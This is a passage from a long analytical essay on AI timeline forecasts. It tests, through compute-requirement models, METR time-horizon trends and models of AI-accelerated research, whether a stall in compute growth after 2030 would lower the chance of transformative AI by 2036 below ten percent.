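| Same centre, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.4% | 95% | 43% | 5% |
| Same centre, standard deviation 5 | 17% | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| Centre 1.5 above, standard deviation 3 | 29% | 95% | 77% | 50% |
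| Centre 8 above, standard deviation 3 | 0.4% | 31% | 8% | 2% |

Under the first distribution, a stall greatly lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2036, but not below 10 percent. The probability already reaches 9 percent by the end of 2030, so the total would stay below 10 percent only if effective compute grew by no more than a factor of about 1.6 over the next six years. Even in a stall, cheaper chips alone would multiply effective compute by 7.5. In the most severe case, a forecaster who reached 2031 without transformative AI would still assign a 13 percent probability to its arrival by 2036.

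A slowdown in compute growth lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2036 more when the distribution over computing requirements is narrow. A narrow distribution puts little probability on requirements just above the 2030 level, so compute has to grow most of the way to the centre of the distribution before the chance of transformative AI becomes large. A wide distribution spreads probability more evenly over the orders of magnitude, so even slow growth raises the chance somewhat.

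The centre of the distribution matters more. If it is moved down to 1.5 orders of magnitude above the 2030 level, roughly where Cotra's requirement falls after adjustment for algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 50 percent in the most severe stall. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a stall brings the forecast below ten percent only when the centre is eight orders of magnitude above the 2030 level, near the top of GATE's range. Premise 2 is therefore false for this family of forecasts at the central requirement used here. It could be true for someone who assumes a much higher requirement, or who uses a narrower distribution and believes that algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute.

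### Whether a fixed requirement exists

An error in the requirement also shifts the forecast date further if compute growth stalls. The 2025 update lowered Davidson's requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, largely on one person's judgement about what share of AI research tasks the AI of 2024 could do. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it increases by that much in about three and a half years. In a stall, the same increase would take six years if algorithms kept improving at their current pace, and 14 if their progress slowed in proportion to compute growth. Two forecasters whose dates are only a few years apart under fast growth could therefore differ by more than a decade if compute growth stalls.

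A harder problem is that there may be no fixed amount of effective compute to estimate. The method assumes that a better algorithm is equivalent to more compute with an older one. *GATE* acknowledges that this does not distinguish algorithms that achieve existing abilities with less compute from new designs that can do previously impossible tasks. If the algorithms of 2020 could not have produced transformative AI at any scale, the requirement cannot be expressed in 2020-equivalent FLOP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, raised a similar objection to Cotra's report, saying he expected a change of approach that no steady rate of algorithmic progress would capture. Astral Codex Ten replied in February 2026 that no such change had yet happened and that scaling laws had mostly held. That supports using effective compute to describe progress so far, but it is weaker evidence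 that the same measure works all the way to transformative AI.

The main bottleneck may also be something other than compute. Commenters on Cotra's 2022 update noted that her median transformative model would need about 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens. More efficient training, synthetic data or other kinds of data could close the gap, but none of these models includes data as a separate constraint. *GATE* also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Beyond that range, extra chips might add little to the largest training run, though developers could still use them for experiments.

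In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still thought it useful for setting bounds. However, the bounds are too loose to show whether the probability is above the ten percent threshold, because in a severe stall, plausible requirements give 2036 forecasts anywhere from 2 to 50 percent. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute but has stopped basing the requirement on the brain. It now considers trends in benchmark performance better evidence of how much further AI has to go.

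## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters who prefer benchmark trends to computing requirements use time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. To forecast transformative AI from this trend, a forecaster has to assume that the growth will continue and that AI becomes transformative at some task length.

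### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear success criteria that a program can check. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

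An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds and t is the time the task takes a person. The constant a is higher for more capable AI, and b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. The 80 percent horizon, where p is 0.8, is always shorter.

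The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. For example, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

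### The trend and its recent acceleration

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50 percent horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months, a factor of 3.3 per year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks, found the same doubling time for the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration comes from the change of tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising GPT-5's by 55 percent.

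GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours in November 2025, according to Metvert's *METR Benchmarking*, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). However, the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to test it. Only 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

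METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the updated measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

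The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which it may have done.

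Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated growth in 2024, when horizons were passing through the easier range, but it cannot explain the increase from about five hours to a work week in less than a year.

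METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, then plots them against those dates. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but it covers a period when developers' compute was also growing several-fold a year. Extending the line to 2036 assumes that compute, or whatever else drove the growth, will keep growing as it did.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues make that assumption explicit. Their starting point is that an AI's horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

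Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and F is an unknown function. If growth rates are measured in logarithms, so that quadrupling counts as twice as much growth as doubling, it follows that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from one percent more effective compute.

Researchers find better algorithms by training AI models to test their ideas, so they need compute for experiments, E. Under the earlier equation for algorithmic progress, when E grows at a steady rate, algorithms improve at λ/β times that rate. If a developer doubled its experimental compute once and then held it fixed, its progress would speed up at first and then gradually slow, because improvements get harder to find.

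If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the ratio of their growth rates was roughly constant too. This means F was approximately a power law over that period. If it remains one, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of horizons.

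### The test on Llama and Qwen

Under a power law, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when algorithms are held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models. Within each family, the models differ in size but are trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

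This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The test used a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, but the same slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in the horizons (the shared-slope R²).

The points flattened at the top, where more compute added less than the line predicted. This may be because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models grew. Developers of the models behind METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute needed to reach each model's prediction error. The R² rose to 0.949, but some flattening remained, and they did not consider the evidence decisive.

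The test also covers only half of the argument. Algorithms are nearly the same within each family, so the results support a constant γ but cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To forecast horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–30 rate after that, and that computing power per dollar would improve as it had since 2018. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

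The slowdown delays the forecast date for AI to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the forecast date is seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

The slowdown delays longer and more reliable horizons more, because more of the doublings they need come after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to 29. Each later doubling then takes 22 months longer. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, it needs two more doublings to reach the same length, which adds 44 months to its delay.

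Some of these dates have already proved too late. The forecast put a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability two years later than the simple trend did. The trend had not reached a week when the paper came out in November 2025, so the forecast date was late 2027 at the earliest, but GPT-6 Astra reached a one-week horizon in 2026. A one-month horizon is about two doublings from one week, which would take seven or eight months at the current pace and a little over a year at the old one. AI would therefore probably reach it before the forecast slowdown had much effect.

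OpenAI has also changed its plans, and in February 2026 it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), a Reuters report in The Manila Times. The forecast depends on how fast spending grows each year, which can't be determined from this total alone.

### What a stall does to the doubling time

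If the two growth rates are proportional, a slowdown changes the doubling time as follows:

new doubling time = old doubling time × log(old compute growth) / log(new compute growth)

If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year, a seven-month doubling time for task length becomes 7 × log 4 / log 1.4, or about 29 months. The current doubling time of 3.6 months becomes about 15 months, so task length would still grow about half as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025.

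| Compute growth per year | Doubling time, old trend | Horizon growth over 2031–36 | Doubling time, current trend | Horizon growth over 2031–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | about 1,200 times | 3.6 months | about 1 million times |
| 2 times | 14 months | 35 times | 7.2 months | about 1,000 times |
| 1.4 times (a stall) | 29 months | 5.6 times | 15 months | 29 times |
| No growth | none | none | none | none |

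The current trend may be a poor guide to the 2030s. Developers have recently moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending. The November figures do not yet show this slowdown. If the argument is right, the doubling time in a stall would be closer to 29 months than to 15.

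### Whether the proportional rule would hold

The acceleration is a problem for the rule. Compute growth would have had to rise from about 4 times a year to about 15 times a year to cut the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 on its own. OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, as its data centre power roughly tripled each year and its chips improved. Something else must have contributed to the acceleration, such as the shift to reinforcement learning or work done by AI on AI research.

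Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded software-only acceleration, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Their equation rules it out by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They describe their forecast as valid only until such acceleration begins.

Including human researchers in the equation changes the result only modestly. With estimates for OpenAI and staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is larger in a stall. Under the same estimates, a seven-month doubling time would rise to about 20 months instead of 29 if staff kept growing at that rate. A developer with flat revenue might stop hiring, but it could add AI researchers, whose number and ability may grow much faster than those of human staff.

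There is now some evidence that AI research work is speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how AI had affected Anthropic's progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

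In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a doubling of speed from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. But he still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, and the benefits of some algorithms may only appear in larger training runs. A stall in compute growth would make both problems more likely, because the number of AI researchers wanting to run experiments could grow much faster than the available compute. The speed-up at Anthropic happened while compute was growing quickly, so it is weak evidence about research with a nearly fixed stock of chips.

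The effect of a stall therefore depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 37. If that rate continued through a stall, the doubling time for task length would rise from seven months to only about 12, compared with 29 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute. AI-driven research could shorten the doubling time further, an assumption built into models that add such research to the horizon trend.

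The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would have the opposite effect. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon increased from two years to seven. AI would then have reached that horizon in late 2032 at the earliest. It did so in 2026, which suggests either that returns have not diminished in this way or that other improvements have more than made up for it.

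### Which horizon would be transformative

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes someone new to the project, such as a contractor, and an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't score.

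These differences matter if transformative AI is defined by its ability to automate science, because science involves choosing research directions as well as completing assigned tasks. METR's November update included work of this kind. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

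AI also does worse on companies' everyday work than on METR's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Critics reply that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of both companies.

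Closing a 33- to 41-fold gap takes a little over five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, that would take about three years at a seven-month doubling time and more than 12 years at 29 months. Disagreement about what METR's tasks measure would therefore matter much more in a stall.

### The probability by 2036

Whitfill and colleagues give no probability of transformative AI, so estimating one requires guessing the horizon at which AI becomes transformative. The table below uses three central guesses for the 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks: one work year, a 40-year career, and 40 times a career. The longest allows for a gap like the one Naam found. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, and the figure stands for an ability far beyond what the benchmark requires.

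Each guess has a standard deviation of five doublings, or a factor of 32. The horizon starts at 40 hours at the end of 2026, and the calculation excludes thresholds that AI has already passed. A stall in compute growth begins at the start of 2031 and immediately slows horizon growth in proportion.

| Central threshold | Doubling time before 2031 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036, compute grows 4 times a year | By end of 2036, stall |
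|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work year | 7 months | 54% | 99% | 74% |
| One work year | 3.6 months | 93% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 40-year career | 7 months | 19% | 89% | 36% |
| 40-year career | 3.6 months | 68% | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 40 times a career | 7 months | 3% | 57% | 8% |
| 40 times a career | 3.6 months | 28% | nearly 100% | 65% |

In a stall, the probability is below ten percent only with the highest threshold and the old doubling time. In all five other cases, it passes ten percent before the stall begins, and in four of them it passes 50 percent by 2036 despite the stall. Premise 2, that a stall would bring every forecast below ten percent, is therefore false for most of these forecasts.

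The figures are too high for anyone who doubts that success on METR's tasks, at any length, would amount to transformative AI. A forecaster who sees a 50 percent chance that no task length would be enough should halve every number in the table. For a 40-year career and the old doubling time, that would still leave 18 percent in a stall.

Forecasts that start from AI's performance on real work are much lower. Suppose AI becomes transformative when it can do ordinary company tasks that take a person a work year, with 80 percent reliability. That is about 13 doublings from OpenAI's 16 minutes. If each doubling took seven months, the horizon would reach a work year in 2034, but if compute growth stalled at the start of 2031, the horizon would be only about six work weeks at the end of 2036. If each doubling took more than about nine months, the horizon would not reach a work year by then even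 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, though four months is too short to establish a doubling time.

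## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts in the third family model the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They matter most to premises 1 and 2 because they already include a slowdown in compute growth around 2030 and still predict automated AI research well before 2036.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa set out an eight-parameter model to check the conclusions of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Kwa's model forecasts f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do.

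One equation gives the speed of research:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is the efficiency of algorithms and β measures how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better. L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks fast enough that it never delays the rest.

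A second equation gives the fraction of tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (log(C × A) − log H))

C × A is the effective compute of the best AI, and H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The logistic function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, so f approaches 1 but never reaches it. The constant v measures how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. He assumes that in January 2026, algorithms were becoming about five times as efficient each year and AI could do between a quarter and half of research tasks. In his model, raising that share from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the midpoints of his ranges for α and ζ, doubling compute speeds up research by 61 percent, and doubling the staff by 16 percent.

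Compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029. The annual growth factor drops to 2 in 2030, then falls linearly to 1.25 in 2058. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year. On this path, compute grows about 48-fold over 2031–36, far less than the 4,100-fold it would grow at the present rate, but it does not slow to a stall until about 2052.

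The model's median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is mid to late 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's level, which Kwa calls "clearly transformative AI". Kwa's judgement is about research output, and the effect on the wider economy could come later.

Kwa made three assumptions that make the forecast date later: AI never automates every task, people can't compensate for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, and capability does not grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. He also assumed that extra compute can speed up research without limit even if the staff stays the same size, which makes the date earlier. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, and he doubts that anyone could test it on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

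### What a stall does in Kwa's model

The equations also give dates for scenarios in which compute growth slows. In the table below, every parameter is at the midpoint of Kwa's range, and only compute growth from the start of 2031 varies.

| Compute growth from 2031 | Date of 99% automation | Tasks automated by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's path (about 2 times a year, slowly falling) | early 2033 | 99.9% |
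| 1.4 times a year (a stall) | early 2034 | 99.6% |
| None | about 2040 | 98.7% |

A stall delays the milestone by about a year. In this calculation, AI does about 97 percent of research tasks by the start of 2031, and algorithms are improving quickly enough to close most of the remaining gap. Only a complete halt in compute growth moves the date beyond 2036, and even then AI does almost 99 percent of the tasks by that year. The central case reaches the milestone in 2034, so a stall would leave the probability of reaching it by the end of 2036 far above ten percent. Premise 2 is therefore false for this model.

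Other parameters matter more than compute growth after 2030. Kwa found that the median date stays before 2036 unless raising f from 50 to 73 percent takes more than 37 times as much effective compute. Stronger diminishing returns, with β at 0.9, move the median date only to 2034. He concluded that it would fall after 2036 only if both parameters were unfavourable.

Based on experiments with this and similar models, Kwa judged that every reasonable forecast puts AI ahead of the best human AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow progress or it "hits a wall". He meant that growth in compute and human research staff slows around 2030, while nobody makes a breakthrough in AI design and developers find nothing new to spend resources on that improves performance. Developers have so far scaled up initial training, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents,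 and the compute an AI uses while answering. Kwa thinks one or two more such methods could keep progress going.

A stall in compute is therefore only part of Kwa's wall, and his model already includes some of that stall, since its growth in both compute and staff drops around 2029. He also names deliberate slowing as a separate cause, which conflicts with premise 3. His judgement also seems to concern a model's central date, and a model with a median of 2040 could easily give a probability above ten percent by 2036.

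### How the AI Futures Model uses compute

The AI Futures Project's larger model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, whereas Kwa combines them. Coding determines how quickly researchers can carry out an experiment. Research taste is the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The model's first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human's research taste.

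The model divides a developer's R&D compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running automated coders. It combines experiments and coding labour as follows:

X = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which the developer completes experiments. E is compute for experiments and K is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and the weight a sets their relative importance. The project's median for ρ is about −0.15, which makes the two inputs slight complements. With a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited coding labour would therefore speed up research only to a limit. The project's 90 percent interval for that limit is wide, from a speed-up of 2 times to about 200 times.

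Research effort is X multiplied by research taste. It improves algorithms through the same kind of equation as in Kwa's model, and better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves both coding and taste. Compute contributes to progress in three ways in the model, because it is used to train the AI, run it and test its ideas. Even so, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software in most simulations.

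The December 2025 version already assumed slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff than the project's previous model did. This change delayed the forecast date for automated coding by about a year, and counting experiment compute as an input delayed it by about another year. Kwa chose his post-2030 compute path to approximate this version's series, so the larger model also assumes that compute will roughly double in 2030 and grow a little more slowly each year after that. The project had not revised the series by August 2026, but one of its members, Brendan Halstead, expected more investment at that time than the series implied.

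A newer forecast may show slower growth in compute. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a scenario by another group, draws on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. In it, yearly growth in the world's AI compute falls from 3.4 times historically to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. These figures measure compute in gigawatts of data centre capacity, so they leave out gains in chip efficiency. If chips did 1.35 times as much work per watt each year, computing power would still grow about 1.7 times a year in 2031.

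### The August 2026 forecasts

The original AI Futures Model extrapolated METR's time horizons to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. The project later considered this a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kwa found that changing one assumption about how horizons grow could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

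In August 2026 the project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a developer's software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20:

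5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = about 21 months

That gives a date in spring 2028. With the same starting point and target, an Automated Coder would arrive after 2030 only if the doubling time were longer than about a year.

The present uplift is the least certain of these numbers. Anthropic's employees reported a geometric mean of 4 in an April 2026 survey. METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The doubling time also comes partly from the employee surveys. Constant exaggeration by employees would affect the doubling time less than the present uplift, but growing exaggeration would make progress look too fast.

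The full model gave about a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. To get from 60 percent to an overall forecast below ten percent, someone would have to expect deliberate slowing to prevent arrival in more than five of every six cases where it was feasible.

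An Automated Coder is narrower than transformative AI. The project's broader milestones are "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans. In August, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was early 2029 or sooner.

Eli Lifland, another member of the project, expects these milestones later. In December 2025 he put the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder at mid-2027 and the median at mid-2032. He gave superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving within a year of an Automated Coder and a 60 percent chance within three. Joining these points with straight lines gives a 38 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2030 and about an 11 percent chance of superintelligence by then. The superintelligence figure leaves out cases in which an Automated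 Coder arrives before mid-2027, which would raise it.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability before a stall | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 70% by January 2030 | nearly 90% by January 2035 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | at least 50% by early 2029 | not used here |
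| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | about 38% by end of 2030 | 50% by mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence | about 11% by end of 2030 | not used here |

Under the timing formula, a stall after 2030 can remove only the probability that comes after it. It could remove at most 20 points of Halstead's 80 percent for an Automated Coder. Even for superintelligence, the hardest milestone, Lifland's forecast reaches 11 percent before a stall would begin, which is just above ten percent and depends on a rough interpolation. Someone who expects slightly slower progress could put superintelligence below ten percent at the end of 2030, and a stall might then keep that forecast below ten percent. A stall would be less likely to do the same for top-expert-dominating AI, which is forecast to arrive earlier.

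These figures depend on the forecasters' judgement as well as on the model. Lifland set his median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. Halstead made his reductions partly to account for unknown factors. Both adjustments leave the probability of an Automated Coder well above ten percent.

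### Why a cut in compute differs from a halt in growth

The AI Futures Project also estimated in 2026 how much a developer's progress would slow if it lost nine tenths of its R&D compute. The median estimate was about sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. This estimate is for losing compute the developer already has, so it doesn't show that progress would nearly stop if compute stopped growing.

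It compares two developers that have just reached the same milestone. One keeps its compute and staff constant, while the other loses 90 percent of its compute and stays at that level. If the first takes one year to reach the next milestone, the second takes about six. Neither developer's compute grows, so the difference reflects the effect of having fewer chips, not the effect of compute growth stopping.

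The calculation treats effective compute as something a developer accumulates:

growth in effective compute per year = yearly training compute × A

A better algorithm makes future training more valuable but does not improve training that has already taken place. After a tenfold cut, the developer keeps its best model but adds to it at a tenth of the former speed, so progress at first slows tenfold. Algorithms continue to improve, and progress partly recovers. Its long-run slowdown N is

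N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where k is the factor by which research effort falls. For example, if losing 90 percent of compute cuts research effort by a factor of 4.5 and β is 0.65, N is about 6. If β were close to zero, so that improvements hardly got harder, the slowdown would be only 4.5 times. If β were extremely high, it would approach the full ten times.

When compute growth halts, the developer still has the same chips for training and experiments, so progress continues at its previous rate at first and then slows as improvements get harder to find. In a stall, compute still grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so progress slows more gradually.

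A long stall can still leave a developer with far less compute than it would otherwise have had. Compared with growth of 4 times a year, a stalled developer has a tenth as much compute after about two years and two months. It still has about a sixth as much as on Kwa's path at the end of 2036. A stall therefore removes much less compute from a forecast that already assumes growth will slow than from one that assumes present growth will continue.

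### Whether research can accelerate on fixed hardware

A stall in compute growth would matter least if AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more chips. If AI did all the research, better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same hardware, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. In a simple model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, rises with research effort to the power λ and falls with A to the power β, because the work gets harder as algorithms improve. If research effort is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

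The dispute is largely about experiments. Automated researchers have to test ideas on the same chips they run on, and better algorithms do not necessarily increase the number of experiments as much as the number of researchers. If experiments do not increase, only the labour part of research effort in Kwa's equation grows, so even with all research automated, acceleration would require α to exceed β. His midpoints, 0.21 for α and 0.65 for β, are far from meeting this condition. If labour and experiments are strict complements, the condition is stricter still, because improvements would have to get easier as algorithms advance. If they did, even a fixed team of humans could set off acceleration.

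It is uncertain how far research labour can substitute for computing. Researchers could learn more from each experiment, run smaller ones, or move to questions that need less computing. Lifland expects such a shift to speed up progress somewhat once developers have vast amounts of AI labour, though the model does not include it.

In the AI Futures Model, better research taste is another way around the limit. An AI with better taste chooses better experiments, so it makes more progress from the same number of them. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, this occurred in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last if only taste was improving,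 so fast progress also required more compute or better coding.

Those numbers rested on little direct evidence about AI's research taste. The project had estimated how quickly taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. *TasteVal* (2026) tests taste directly by comparing AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, and relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It also examines a second model, which counts only the extra research AI could do per unit of computing. In that model, the gain is too small for self-sustaining acceleration, but *TasteVal* identifies better taste as a source of acceleration that the model omits. Applying *TasteVal*'s results to this question requires assuming that taste improves as quickly in a leading developer's research as on the test.

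By August, the AI model Claude Opus 5 had matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers in early results from another taste evaluation, by P-Zero Research. In an update that month, Lifland increased his estimated rate of improvement in AI's taste by about a tenth. The same update made very fast progress less likely by including the time a developer needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms.

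In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that research has steps that must follow one another, and that only a finite number of researchers can work usefully at once. Standard models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. More chips would not remove these limits. They allow more experiments to run side by side, but a single training run still has to complete its computations in order. A million AI researchers would also need to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work.

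He calls the means of dividing and combining this work parallelization technology, and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. If the technology keeps pace with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than AI algorithms improve, progress still accelerates without limit, but more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, full automation may speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

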